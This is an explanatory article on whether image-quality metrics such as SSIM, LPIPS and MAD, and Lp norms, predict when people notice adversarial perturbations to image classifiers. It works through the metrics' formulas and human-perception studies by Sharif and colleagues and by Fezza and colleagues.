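# Do SSIM and other full-reference metrics track whether people notice adversarial changes to images and audio?

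## Metrics, thresholds and tests of noticing

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model, such as a photograph or a voice recording, that somebody has deliberately altered to make the model get it wrong. The alteration is usually faint. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) describe a typical case in which a neural network labels a photograph "ice bear" with 85.8% confidence. After an attacker adds a little noise, the network labels it "dishwasher" with 100% confidence, though a person still sees the same bear. With sound, the attacker adds noise to a recording so that a speech recogniser transcribes words that nobody spoke.

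Part of the worry about an adversarial change is that people would not notice it, and papers on these attacks often call such changes imperceptible. Researchers often support this claim with a good score on a full-reference metric, which compares the altered image or recording with its original, instead of testing whether people notice the change.

### The attacker's budget

Attack researchers usually write the task as an optimisation problem. Call the original x, the altered version x′ and the correct label y. The attacker looks for the x′ that solves

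maximise loss(x′, y), subject to d(x, x′) ≤ ε.

The loss is a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from the correct label. The function d measures how far the altered file is from the original, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change that the attacker may make under that measure. (Some attacks turn the problem round and look for the smallest d that still produces a wrong label.)

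The constraint on an attack contains all its assumptions about human perception. In *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues spell out the assumption that the images within the budget are exactly those a human inspector cannot tell from the original. If the budget includes changes that people notice, researchers work on defending against attacks that an inspector would have caught anyway. The more dangerous mistake is to exclude changes that people miss, because an attacker can use them to get past both the defence and the inspector.

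Most papers use an Lp norm for d. An Lp norm measures the size of a change directly from the differences in pixel values or audio samples. For a list of differences v, it is (Σ|vᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p). Three versions account for nearly all uses. L0 counts the values that changed, L2 is the Euclidean length of v, and L∞ is the largest single change.

The L2 and L∞ norms can disagree about which of two changes is larger. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels holds 268,203 numbers, each from 0 to 255. Adding 1 to every number gives an L∞ of 1 and an L2 of about 518. Changing a single number by 128 gives 128 for both norms, so this change is 128 times larger than the first by L∞ but about four times smaller by L2. Neither calculation depends on where in the picture the change falls or what surrounds it, which is the core of Fezza and colleagues' complaint about the norms. For audio, one alternative from hearing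 research is the masking threshold, a predicted level below which louder sound nearby in time and frequency hides an added sound. For images, the usual alternatives are SSIM and LPIPS.

### How SSIM works

Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, introduced the structural similarity index, SSIM, to judge compressed pictures. The calculation slides a small window across both images. At each position it takes the mean brightness of the two patches (μ and μ′), their standard deviations (σ and σ′), which serve as a measure of contrast, and the covariance between them (cov), which is high when the patches brighten and darken in the same places. The original definition multiplies three terms, for luminance, contrast and structure. With the usual choice of constants the contrast and structure terms merge, which leaves two:

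l = (2μμ′ + C₁) / (μ² + μ′² + C₁)

cs = (2cov + C₂) / (σ² + σ′² + C₂)

SSIM = l × cs

Identical patches have an SSIM of 1, and the score for the whole picture is the average over all windows. The constants are C₁ = (0.01 × L)² and C₂ = (0.03 × L)², where L is the range of pixel values. For 8-bit images L is 255, so C₁ is about 6.5 and C₂ about 58.5.

The formula looks unlike an error measure, but a line of algebra turns it into one. Subtract each term from 1:

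1 − l = (μ − μ′)² / (μ² + μ′² + C₁)

1 − cs = (σ² + σ′² − 2cov) / (σ² + σ′² + C₂)

The numerator of the luminance expression is the squared difference in mean brightness. The numerator of the other expression is the variance of x′ − x, which is the mean squared difference between the patches after subtracting each patch's own mean. Both expressions are therefore squared errors divided by the local energy of the signal. Brunet, Vrscay and Wang (2012), in *On the Mathematical Properties of the Structural Similarity Index*, proved more generally that the square root of each expression is a normalised root-mean-square error and a proper mathematical distance.

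SSIM's contrast-structure term, cs, takes perception into account by dividing the variance of the difference between two patches by the sum of their own variances and a constant, 58.5. This quotient is 1 − cs. Suppose an attack adds noise with a standard deviation of 4 grey levels, uncorrelated with the picture, so that the variance of the difference is 16 everywhere. A patch of gravel or foliage with a standard deviation of 40 has a variance of 1,600 before the attack and 1,616 after it, so 1 − cs is 16 / (1,600 + 1,616 + 58.5), or about 0.005, and cs is 0.995. In a nearly flat patch of sky with a standard deviation of 2, the same noise gives 16 / (4 + 20 + 58.5), or about 0.19, and cs drops to 0.81. An Lp norm would give the same value for both patches.

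People behave in roughly this way, since noise that stands out against a clear sky can be invisible in gravel. Vision scientists call this masking, where one part of an image makes another part that is nearby or similar in pattern harder to see. The luminance term is similarly linked to Weber's law, the finding that the smallest change people can detect grows in proportion to the background level. Venkataramanan, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity*, show that each term depends almost entirely on relative rather than absolute change, as long as the constants are small compared with the signal. The constants matter where the signal is weak. Without C₂, the faintest noise on a perfectly flat patch would send the contrast-structure term to zero.

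*Understanding SSIM* (2020) disputes the analogy between SSIM and Weber's law and masking, arguing that those describe a stimulus on a background within one image, whereas SSIM compares two separate images. That objection seems too strong for added noise, since the original patch is the background and the perturbation is the stimulus. The paper's counterexamples are harder to dismiss. Hardly anyone could tell a pure black image from one with every pixel at 2 out of 255, but SSIM's luminance term for the pair is about 0.62. The same two-level difference from white gives a score above 0.9999. SSIM can also miss obvious colour differences, because many programs convert pictures to grey before they compute it. *Understanding SSIM* includes pairs of flat colours that plainly differ but still score about 0.99, a value that people commonly read as "indistinguishable".

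Averaging SSIM over a whole picture can also hide local changes. If flat sky fills 5% of the picture and texture fills the rest, the earlier noise of standard deviation 4 gives an average of about 0.986. If viewers notice the noise at all, they will probably notice it in the sky, which has little effect on the average.

Wang and colleagues designed SSIM to predict image quality and deliberately left out detection, so it was not built to support claims that nobody will notice a change. They say outright that a distortion can be clearly visible without being objectionable. In their demonstration, they distort a photograph of a boat in five ways, each with a mean squared error of 210. SSIM is 0.69 for JPEG compression, 0.71 for blur, 0.77 for scattered black and white specks, 0.92 for stretched contrast and 0.99 for a uniform shift in brightness. They describe the contrast-stretched boat as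 easy to tell from the original, but count its high score as a success because the picture still looks good and a simple adjustment would nearly restore it. They also list it as an advantage that SSIM does not rely on experiments about the threshold of visibility.

SSIM also exists in several versions, and Venkataramanan and colleagues compared thirteen that are publicly available. Some use a Gaussian window 11 pixels wide and others a square one of 8 by 8. Some shrink large pictures before comparing them. Some use only brightness, while others combine it with the colour channels, using weights such as 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. On TID2013, a collection of 3,000 distorted pictures with human ratings, the correlation between score and rating ranged from 0.667 to 0.802 depending on the software. An SSIM of 0.98 may therefore not describe the same amount of change in two different papers. The choice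 of window matters more for small images, because an 11-pixel window spans a third of a thumbnail 32 pixels wide.

### How LPIPS works

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares the activity that two images produce inside a network that has learned to recognise objects. To recognise objects, the network must build some internal description of what images contain, so images that look alike to people may also produce similar activity inside it. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into a distance in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. The standard computation is as follows.

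1. Feed both images through the same pre-trained image classifier, for instance one called VGG, and record the activations at several layers (five in the case of VGG). At each layer the record is a grid of positions, with a list of numbers, one per channel, at every position.
2. At each position, rescale the list to length 1. This discards how strongly the layer responded there and keeps the pattern across channels.
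3. Subtract one image's rescaled list from the other's.
4. Multiply each channel's difference by a learned weight for that channel, then square the results and add them up.
5. Average over all positions in the layer, and add the averages for all the layers.

In symbols, with ŷ and ŷ′ for the rescaled activations at a position and wₗ for the weights at layer l,

d(x, x′) = Σₗ (1 / HₗWₗ) Σ ‖wₗ ⊙ (ŷₗ − ŷ′ₗ)‖²,

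where the inner sum runs over the Hₗ × Wₗ positions and ⊙ means multiplication channel by channel. Identical images give 0. *Locally Adaptive Structure and Texture Similarity for Image Quality Assessment* (2021) puts it more compactly, as a weighted mean squared error between normalised feature maps. So LPIPS, like SSIM, is at bottom a squared error after normalisation, only in a far stranger space than that of pixels.

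Zhang and colleagues fitted the weights to human judgements. They cut 64-by-64-pixel patches out of photographs, distorted each patch in two ways, and asked workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk which version was closer to the original. Each judgement took about three seconds. The training set had about 151,000 of these triplets, with two judgements each. The researchers froze the classifier and used it to compute the distance from the original to each distorted version. They trained the channel weights (1,472 for VGG) together with a small extra network that predicted the human choice from the two distances. The distortions included noise, blur, colour shifts, small warps, compression and the artefacts of image-processing networks, but no attacks on a classifier.

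On separate test patches, with five judgements each, a person agreed with other people 73.9% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. SSIM scored 63.1% and plain L2 distance 63.2%. The classifiers' activations, before any fitting, scored between 67.0% and 68.9%. Learned weights added only 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points on the output of real image-processing software. This helps explain why Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, could leave the weights out of the version they used for attacks.

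LPIPS therefore seems to track what people see modestly better than SSIM does. However, it was fitted to people's answers about which of two distorted images is closer to the original. People can answer that question whether both distortions are obvious or both are invisible, so their answers don't directly show where noticing begins.

### Four things to ask a viewer

"Imperceptible" can mean several things, and researchers test them in different ways.

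The strictest reading is that people cannot find any difference between the altered file and its original. A same-different test checks this. In the one Zhang and colleagues ran alongside their main study, a viewer saw a reference patch for one second, a gap of 250 milliseconds, then a second patch for one second, and said whether the two were the same. Researchers can use answers like these to estimate the just noticeable difference (JND), the size of change at which an observer starts to detect it under a stated test procedure. The definition includes the procedure because viewers who get a one-second glimpse will have different JNDs for the same picture from viewers who can switch back and forth at leisure.

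The method of adjustment measures the JND more directly. In the experiment by Sen and colleagues, participants pressed an arrow key to strengthen a perturbation one step at a time and submitted the picture when it became just noticeably different from the original. This is quick and yields a threshold for every person and every kind of change, but each participant has to decide what "just noticeable" means. Participants also watch the change grow, so they may learn where to look, an advantage that someone who saw only the final picture would not have.

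The standard way to measure how much a difference bothers people is an impairment rating. Fezza and colleagues put the original on the left of a screen and the altered version on the right, told viewers which was which, and had them grade the damage as imperceptible (5), perceptible but not annoying (4), slightly annoying (3), annoying (2) or very annoying (1). The average over viewers is the mean opinion score (MOS). Listening tests for speech use similar five-point scales, and PESQ, the standard full-reference score for speech, predicts such ratings. The scale combines detection with annoyance, and only the step from 5 to 4 concerns noticing. Averaging can obscure even that step, because a MOS of 4.5 results when half the viewers see no change and the other half see one that doesn't annoy them.

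Both of these set-ups give the viewer the original, which people often don't have outside the laboratory, as Sen and colleagues admit about their own design. In a single-stimulus test, the participant sees or hears one file and says whether it looks or sounds altered. This test can be much easier for an attacker to pass. For example, a uniform shift in brightness may be plain next to the original but look like ordinary lighting without it. A change that people cannot find with the original in front of them should also go unnoticed without it, but a change that passes a single-stimulus test may still be obvious in a comparison.

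The loosest reading of "unnoticed" is that people can still tell what the picture shows or what the speaker said, which is tested by asking them to name the content. Laidlaw and colleagues distinguish threats limited to changes a person cannot perceive from a broader kind, which covers any change that leaves the true class intact for a person while the model gets it wrong. The broader kind includes a bright printed patch stuck on a photograph, which everybody sees. A study in which 99% of participants still recognise the cat in an altered photograph therefore doesn't show whether anyone noticed the attack.

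### Hits and false alarms

Suppose half the viewers in a same-different test say "different" when they see the altered picture. Whether that is a lot depends on how often the same viewers say "different" when nothing has changed. People do this more often than one might expect, especially when they know the experiment is about hidden changes.

Signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that deals with such decisions, calls a correct report of a change a hit and a report of a change that nobody made a false alarm. It combines the two rates in an index of sensitivity:

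d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and smaller proportions give negative numbers. A d′ of 0 means that the viewer cannot tell altered from unaltered. (This d′ is unrelated to the distance d in the attacker's constraint.) With 50% hits and 4% false alarms, d′ is 0 − (−1.75), or 1.75, and people are detecting the change fairly well. With 50% hits and 40% false alarms, d′ is 0.25, which is not far from guessing. A paper that reports only the 50% hit rate leaves out the false-alarm rate, which readers need to distinguish these two cases.

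Viewers with the same sensitivity can also have very different hit rates, depending on how readily they say "different". If d′ is 1, a viewer with a false-alarm rate of 4% will score about 23% hits, and one with a false-alarm rate of 40% will score about 77%. Instructions and pay can shift viewers within that range without changing what they see. The formula is designed for yes-or-no reports about a single stimulus. It is a rough guide for same-different tests, which need a more elaborate version.

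Studies can easily measure false alarms by including identical pairs. Zhang and colleagues did this to check attention. Each participant saw 160 test pairs and 40 check pairs, of which 32 were identical and 8 had heavy noise. Participants marked 70.4% of the check pairs "same". Even if all of those answers were for identical pairs, participants called about 12% of the identical pairs different. The true rate is higher if anyone marked a noisy pair "same". A study can't measure false alarms this way if every pair contains a real change and the viewer always knows which picture was altered.

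### What a correlation can and cannot carry

Most studies that compare metric scores with human scores report a correlation. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. It is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. Spearman's coefficient is the same calculation on ranks, so it measures only how closely the metric's ordering of the pairs of original and altered versions matches people's. Both coefficients run from −1 to 1. The sign depends on whether the metric and the human scale each rise or fall with similarity; SSIM rises and LPIPS falls.

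Researchers often transform the metric's scores with a fitted curve before computing Pearson's coefficient, because the relationship between scores and ratings is rarely linear. In the comparison by Venkataramanan and colleagues, a curve with five adjustable parameters raised the correlation of one SSIM program from 0.73 to 0.86 on LIVE, a standard set of pictures. But a curve fitted to one dataset can work poorly on another. When they fitted the curve on a set of videos and applied it to the LIVE pictures, the typical error in predicted quality was 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for a curve fitted on the pictures themselves.

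The mix of distortions matters at least as much. TensorFlow's SSIM function correlates with ratings at 0.924 on the compressed pictures in TID2013, but at 0.677 on the full collection, which has 24 kinds of distortion. It ranks pictures well within one family of distortions but much less well across families.

The range of severity also affects the correlation. If a metric predicts MOS with a typical error of 0.4, and the pictures run from flawless to ruined with a standard deviation of 1.2 in their true scores, the correlation will be about 0.95. Claims of imperceptibility concern only the faint changes. If the test is limited to those, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the same metric with the same error correlates at about 0.45.

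Averaging has the opposite effect and raises the correlation. A pair-level correlation uses every original-altered pair, while an attack-level correlation first averages over all the pictures that went through the same attack setting. If the metric's errors on single pictures were as large as the true differences between settings, the pair-level correlation would be about 0.71. Averaging over 20 pictures per setting would raise it to about 0.98, without making the metric any more accurate on a given picture. The meaning of a correlation also depends on what each point represents. Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.928 between their "which is closer?" test and their same-different test, but each point is a metric, so the result means that metrics that did well on one test tended to do well on the other.

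Even a perfect correlation between a metric and human judgements does not establish the score at which people start to notice a change. For example, if the Spearman correlation is exactly 1, cubing every score preserves the order of the pairs, and therefore the correlation, but changes a score of 0.98 to 0.94. Finding the threshold requires a detection experiment that measures hits and false alarms at several levels of the metric. Laidlaw and colleagues define a threshold of perceptibility on an ideal measure of how different two images look to people, and they allow even that threshold to depend on the image. If the threshold on a metric differs between images or kinds of attack, no single cut-off will work for all of them, however high the correlation.

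## A 2018 test of norm limits, with SSIM pushed up and down

In *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation*, Rozsa, Rudd and Boult (2016) argued that Lp norms match human perception poorly and proposed the perceptual adversarial similarity score (PASS). To compute PASS, a program shifts, rotates or tilts the altered picture to align it with the original as closely as possible, then calculates the SSIM between the two. Under their definition, a misclassified picture counts as adversarial only if its PASS reaches a chosen threshold.

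They included the alignment step to allow some visible changes, such as a face seen from a slightly different angle, as long as the result is a plausible view of the same thing. But they also presented PASS as a way to enforce imperceptibility, and they reported no viewing study to support this. A survey of the field, *Adversarial Examples* (2017), then described the SSIM part of PASS as a measure of just noticeable difference.

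Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2018), in *Facial Attributes*, set the threshold at an SSIM of 0.95, citing a pilot study of JPEG compression by Flynn, Ward and colleagues (2013), in *Image Quality Assessment Using the SSIM and the Just Noticeable Difference Paradigm*. In that pilot, 30 volunteers compared six small grey photographs with compressed copies and answered "identical" or "different". The SSIM at which at least half of the participants failed to see a difference was 0.96 for four photographs and 0.92 for two, an average of about 0.95. So even for JPEG compression, roughly half the viewers still notice the change at 0.95, and the level varies by picture. At an SSIM of 0.94, 68% of participants called a landscape identical to its original, but only 23% said so of an eagle.

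### Necessary and sufficient limits

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, tested norm limits on people and also varied SSIM. They split the usual assumption about a limit, d(x, x′) ≤ ε, into two claims. The first is that the limit is necessary for perceptual similarity, meaning that every picture that looks similar to the original falls within it. The second is that the limit is sufficient, meaning that every picture within it looks similar to the original.

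The 2018 paper's evidence that images can look alike without a small norm between them came from other researchers' work on rotated and shifted images. In two examples, slightly moving a 32-by-32-pixel photograph made a network label a dog as a cat and a horse as a truck. A person sees nearly the same picture, but the norms are very large. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values changed, L2 was at least 15.83 out of a possible 55.43, and L∞ was at least 0.87 out of 1. A limit loose enough to include these pictures would allow almost any change to an image, and training a defence with a tighter limit would leave them out.

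Sufficiency fails if any picture within the limit looks different from the original. A defence that trains a network to give the same answer for every picture within the limit may then teach it to give some pictures labels that no person would.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, later showed how hard it would be to repair both faults, if "similar" means "has the same label". Suppose that some distance always puts pictures with the same label closer together than pictures with different labels. Anyone could then store one example of each class, give each new picture the label of the nearest example, and never make a mistake. Building such a distance is therefore as hard as building a perfect classifier. (The proof is about labels, so it leaves open how hard it is to predict whether people notice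 a change.)

### Asking people to name the picture

To test sufficiency, Sharif and colleagues had separate groups of people name what was in the original and altered pictures. The pictures were definitely dissimilar if the groups disagreed, and the researchers counted them as likely similar if the groups agreed. They doubted that they would learn much by asking people how similar two pictures were, because pictures can be similar in many ways.

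The researchers recruited 399 people in the United States through Prolific, a crowdsourcing site, and paid each $1 for about six minutes' work. Each participant saw 25 pictures, each at three sizes, chose one of ten labels for each picture, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The pictures came from two collections: MNIST, which contains handwritten digits measuring 28 by 28 pixels, and CIFAR10, which contains 32-by-32 colour photographs of animals and vehicles. They ran one experiment for each of L0, L2 and L∞, with three groups of participants in each. One group saw the originals, another saw adversarial pictures that were not designed to mislead people, and the third saw pictures at a similar distance from the originals that were designed to mislead both people and the network.

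The L0 experiment used 75 digits and 201 participants. A standard attack fooled the network on 68 of them by changing an average of 4.90% of the pixels, about 38 of 784. For the misleading set, a member of the team altered all 75 digits by hand in a photo editor while watching the network's output, and changed 4.48% of the pixels, about 35. Participants correctly named 95% of the originals, 97% of the ordinary adversarial digits and 3% of the hand-edited ones. Guessing among ten labels would give 10%, so people were reading the hand-edited digits as different digits. Their average confidence was still 4.19 out of 5.

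Tramèr and colleagues showed that this did not depend on a skilled editor by writing a program that alters a digit by borrowing from the closest example of another class. For 55% of the digits it altered under L0, more than 70% of the judges agreed on the new label. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, shows that the problem arises even without an attack. In his MNIST examples, L0, L1 (the sum of the absolute differences) and L2 each put some digits of different classes closer together than a digit and a noisy copy of itself.

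### The same norm with high and low SSIM

The other two experiments provide more evidence about SSIM. Each used 100 CIFAR10 photographs and 99 participants, and the researchers raised SSIM for one group's pictures and lowered it for another's.

In the L2 experiment, every altered picture was at a distance of exactly 6 from its original. To vary SSIM, Sharif and colleagues used a procedure published by the metric's designers. It adjusts the pixels of a distorted copy slightly in the direction that raises SSIM, restores the original squared error, and repeats. Reversing the direction lowers SSIM. In the designers' demonstration, a noisy photograph of a boat ended up with an SSIM of either 0.93 or −0.54, depending on the direction, at the same mean squared error. SSIM turns negative when light and dark areas partly swap places, which makes the covariance negative. Sharif and colleagues started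 the attack from a high-SSIM picture for one group and a low-SSIM picture for the other, and rescaled the perturbation to a length of 6 after every step.

In the L∞ experiment, the researchers set the limit at 0.1 and raised or lowered SSIM after each step of the attack.

| Experiment | Measure | Originals | SSIM raised | SSIM lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 = 6 | Correct labels | 93% | 89% | 57% |
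| L2 = 6 | Mean confidence (1 to 5) | 4.31 | 4.37 | 2.97 |
| L∞ = 0.1 | Correct labels | 91% | 79% | 36% |
| L∞ = 0.1 | Mean confidence (1 to 5) | 4.45 | 3.98 | 3.04 |

The two altered sets in the L2 experiment have the same L2, so if L2 determined similarity, accuracy would be the same for both. Instead, it differed by 32 percentage points. This is good evidence that SSIM carries information about what people see that L2 misses, and SSIM's formula suggests why. Raising SSIM without reducing L2 requires moving the error into busy patches, where it lowers SSIM less, and preserving the pattern of light and dark. Lowering SSIM damages that pattern, which people presumably need to recognise a frog or a truck.

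The gap under L∞ was larger, at 43 points, but harder to interpret because a picture of this size with an L∞ of 0.1 can have any L2 up to about 5.5. Lowering SSIM after every step may have pushed more pixel values to the limit, in which case the low-SSIM pictures also had a larger L2 and some of the gap came from the greater amount of change. Sharif and colleagues give no L2 figures for this experiment that would show whether this happened.

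Both experiments also compare pictures with SSIM pushed up to pictures with SSIM pushed down, with no group that saw the same attack with SSIM left alone. The researchers don't report the SSIM values that the pictures reached. The results therefore show that SSIM can matter a great deal at a fixed norm, but they don't show how well it would rank ordinary attacks or where a cut-off should go.

These are also large perturbations. An L2 of 6 spread over 3,072 values is a root-mean-square change of about 0.11, or 28 levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The L∞ limit of 0.1 allows each value to change by about 25 levels, and even with SSIM raised, accuracy fell by 12 points. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues later ran a small human study of CIFAR10 attacks limited to 8 levels (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, 2024). They estimated that about 10%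 of the attacked pictures no longer fitted their original label, so L∞ is insufficient even at 8 levels, though the effect is much smaller. They also cite evidence that attacks fool people more easily when the target network has been trained to resist attacks. The networks that Sharif and colleagues attacked had this training, so attacks on less resistant networks might have produced fewer misleading pictures.

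### Swapped faces and shifted horses

Sharif and colleagues did not recommend replacing the norms with SSIM, because they had found pictures that SSIM scores as similar but people see as different, and the reverse.

Two pictures of different animals had an SSIM of 0.89. A portrait and a copy with another person's face swapped in (the two faces were Judi Dench's and Daniel Craig's) scored 0.95. Adding uniform noise to the original animal picture and portrait left their subjects unchanged but gave lower scores of 0.77 and 0.87. A high SSIM therefore doesn't guarantee that two pictures are similar. This is partly because SSIM is averaged over windows. If a swapped face filled 10% of a picture and scored 0.5 there, while everything else scored 1, the average would be 0.95. Noise spread over the whole picture lowers the score in every window.

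A high SSIM is also not necessary for two images to look alike. The slightly moved horse from the earlier example had an SSIM of only 0.36 with its original. SSIM compares patches at the same coordinates, and in a 32-pixel thumbnail even a small shift puts a different part of the horse in each window. The alignment step in PASS handles this case, but it doesn't help with the swapped face, which scored 0.95, the cut-off that Rozsa, Günther and colleagues had adopted.

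Sharif and colleagues point out that simple combinations of these measures have the same faults. The moved horse still fails if a picture must have both a small L2 and a high SSIM, and the swapped face still passes if either one is enough.

No participants judged these pairs, and a handful of chosen examples can't show how often SSIM goes wrong. Some of the examples are also weaker evidence against SSIM if the question is whether people notice a change. Someone comparing the noisy animal picture with its original might well spot the noise, so a score of 0.77 would not be a mistake. A viewer could also notice that the horse had moved. The swapped face is a failure either way, because it changes who is in the picture and would be obvious next to the original.

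These examples are compatible with the results of the L2 experiment. In that experiment, SSIM distinguished two versions of the same photograph that had the same amount of error, while in the counterexamples it has to rank a swap against noise or a shift. Its correlations are also weaker on collections that mix many kinds of distortion, which suggests that it has difficulty comparing one kind with another.

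### Naming a picture and noticing a change

The study's main limit is that participants only had to name the picture, so their correct answers don't show whether they noticed a change. The participants who labelled the ordinary adversarial digits were 97% correct, but nobody asked them whether they saw stray marks, even though about 38 pixels had changed in each digit.

This weakens one of the study's conclusions. Sharif and colleagues found no published L2 limit for imperceptible changes, so they chose 6 by experiment. They called it a reasonable bound because accuracy on the high-SSIM pictures was not significantly below accuracy on the originals. That result supports the claim that a carefully made attack at this distance can leave the object recognisable, but not that the attack is imperceptible. An average change of 28 levels would probably be easy to see next to the original.

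Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, made much the same criticism. They argued that people mislabelling a low-resolution thumbnail is little evidence of how well they notice small changes in a normal-sized picture, because people can notice such changes well before they would label the picture differently. They also objected that the design needs a distance fixed in advance and covers only three norms.

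Sharif and colleagues acknowledged that asking people to name what an image showed was a proxy. They gave the example of airport security staff looking for people in disguise, where the relevant test is whether an observer can reliably tell an adversarial image from an ordinary one. Lacking a better measure, they recommended that future work test attacks on people as well as computing a similarity score.

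## A 2019 laboratory rating study of fifteen image metrics

Sharif and colleagues had no better measure to replace the norms. A year later, Fezza and colleagues looked for one. They asked people to rate the visible damage in attacked photographs, then compared the ratings with fifteen full-reference metrics and three norms. The rankings from all fifteen metrics closely matched the viewers' rankings, with Spearman correlations above 0.9.

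### Twelve photographs and 360 altered copies

The researchers chose twelve photographs of indoor and outdoor scenes, with a wide range of colour and texture, from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures used to train and test image classifiers. They cropped each one to 299 by 299 pixels, the input size of the network they were attacking, so that resizing would not add distortion.

They then ran six attacks on every photograph. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, moving each pixel value by the same amount in whichever direction raises the network's loss. BIM, PGD and MIM repeat smaller steps of this kind. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack search for a small change that alters the label. Each attack ran at five strengths, which gave 12 × 6 × 5 = 360 altered pictures.

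Fezza and colleagues chose attack strengths to cover the whole rating scale, from invisible changes to ruined images. The FGSM limit runs from 0.002 to 0.4, a factor of 200, and the BIM limit from 0.003 to 3. Networks of this type usually take pixel values from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 1. On either scale, a limit of 3 is wider than the full range of values, so it doesn't restrict the changes.

Eighteen non-experts who had passed tests of eyesight and colour vision rated the pictures, one person at a time, in a room with controlled lighting and grey walls. They sat at seven times the height of the picture, or about 65 cm on a 27-inch full HD screen. They saw each original and its altered version side by side, knowing which was the original, and then had about five seconds to grade the damage on the impairment scale, where 5 means imperceptible. They practised on two other photographs first, and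 the ratings took three sessions of up to 20 minutes.

Fezza and colleagues describe no control pairs in which both pictures were the original, so the viewers' false-alarm rate is unknown. If a picture averages 4.8, a few viewers may have seen the change, or a few may have answered 4 because they knew which picture was altered. The results suggest indirectly that false alarms were not frequent. The averages clustered between 4.5 and 5, mainly because DeepFool often made changes that nobody could detect, and frequent false alarms would have lowered those pictures' averages. But this is weak evidence, because an average of 4.5 can still include many answers of 4.

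### What correlated with the ratings

The table gives results for the best metric, for SSIM and PSNR, and for the norms. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, is based on the mean squared difference between pixels. The typical error is the root-mean-square difference between the metric's predicted rating and the actual MOS, in points on the five-point scale.

| Measure | Pearson | Spearman | Typical error |
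|---|---|---|---|
| MAD | 0.977 | 0.973 | 0.275 |
| PSNR | 0.962 | 0.958 | 0.357 |
| SSIM | 0.936 | 0.939 | 0.416 |
| L2 | 0.914 | 0.958 | 0.533 |
| L0 | 0.885 | 0.915 | 0.613 |
| L∞ | 0.517 | 0.645 | 1.12 |

(SSIM's figures don't quite fit together. The typical error should equal the spread of the ratings times √(1 − r²), where r is the Pearson correlation. The other rows all imply a spread of about 1.3 points, but SSIM's implies 1.18. Either its correlation should be about 0.95 or its error about 0.46. It stays behind PSNR in both cases.)

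Fezza and colleagues concluded that the norms are unsuitable for measuring visible change and that the metrics are "a solid alternative". They attributed the metrics' success to features that imitate human vision. They rated L2 as acceptable but below the metrics.

The results for L∞ support them. L∞ doesn't measure how many values changed. FGSM tends to change nearly all of them by the full limit, while DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner can concentrate the change in fewer places, so very different images can have the same L∞ value.

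For L2 the conclusion doesn't hold. PSNR contains no model of human vision, and it is just L2 on another scale. For a picture with n values from 0 to 255,

PSNR = 20 × log₁₀(255√n / L2).

All the pictures were the same size, so PSNR falls whenever L2 rises. The two measures therefore rank the pictures in opposite orders, which is why their Spearman correlations are identical at 0.958, compared with 0.939 for SSIM. L2 ranked the pictures better than thirteen of the fifteen metrics, tied with PSNR, and did worse only than MAD.

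L2 and PSNR carry the same information about each picture, but L2 has a lower Pearson coefficient, at 0.914 against 0.962. The difference arises because the researchers fitted a five-parameter curve to each measure before computing the coefficient, and that curve evidently suited PSNR's logarithm better than raw L2. Even by this coefficient, L2 beats seven of the fifteen metrics. An attack designer who already limits L2 would gain nothing in this test by switching to SSIM.

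PSNR probably did so well because the six attacks are similar. All of them follow the network's gradient and add something like noise to the picture, and PSNR is good at ranking amounts of noise. *Most apparent distortion* (Larson and Chandler, 2010) compared metrics on LIVE, the standard set of rated pictures. On pictures with added white noise, PSNR had a Spearman correlation of 0.985 with the ratings, against 0.969 for SSIM. Over the whole set, which also includes blur, compression and transmission errors, PSNR dropped to 0.876 and SSIM only to 0.947. L2's good result may therefore not extend to attacks that shift colours, move edges or paint a patch.

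### How MAD works

The best metric in the study was MAD ("most apparent distortion"), which Larson and Chandler developed. They had noticed that they used different strategies to judge good and bad pictures. They compared a nearly perfect copy with the original point by point to find flaws, but when the damage was obvious, they looked past it and judged how well they could still make out the subject. MAD computes a separate distance for each strategy and combines the two.

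The detection distance is a simple model of masking:

1. Convert both pictures from pixel values to perceived lightness, and subtract one from the other.
2. Filter the difference to weaken very fine patterns, to which the eye is less sensitive.
3. Divide the picture into overlapping blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. In each block, compare the contrast of the difference with the contrast of the original. If the original has more, assume that it hides the change and count the block as zero.
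4. In the remaining blocks, multiply the excess contrast (on a logarithmic scale) by the mean squared error, then combine the blocks into one number.

The appearance distance does not account for masking. The program passes each picture through 20 filters, which respond to patterns of five sizes in four orientations, and compares how spread out, lopsided and heavy-tailed the values are in each filtered block. Coarse patterns get up to twelve times the weight of the finest. Heavy blur changes these statistics a lot because it removes texture that the filters detect.

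The blend is a weighted geometric mean,

MAD = detection^α × appearance^(1 − α), with α = 1 / (1 + 0.467 × detection^0.130).

The fainter the visible damage, the closer α is to 1 and the more the detection distance counts. The value of α falls gradually, from 0.84 at a detection distance of 0.001 to 0.54 at a distance of 100.

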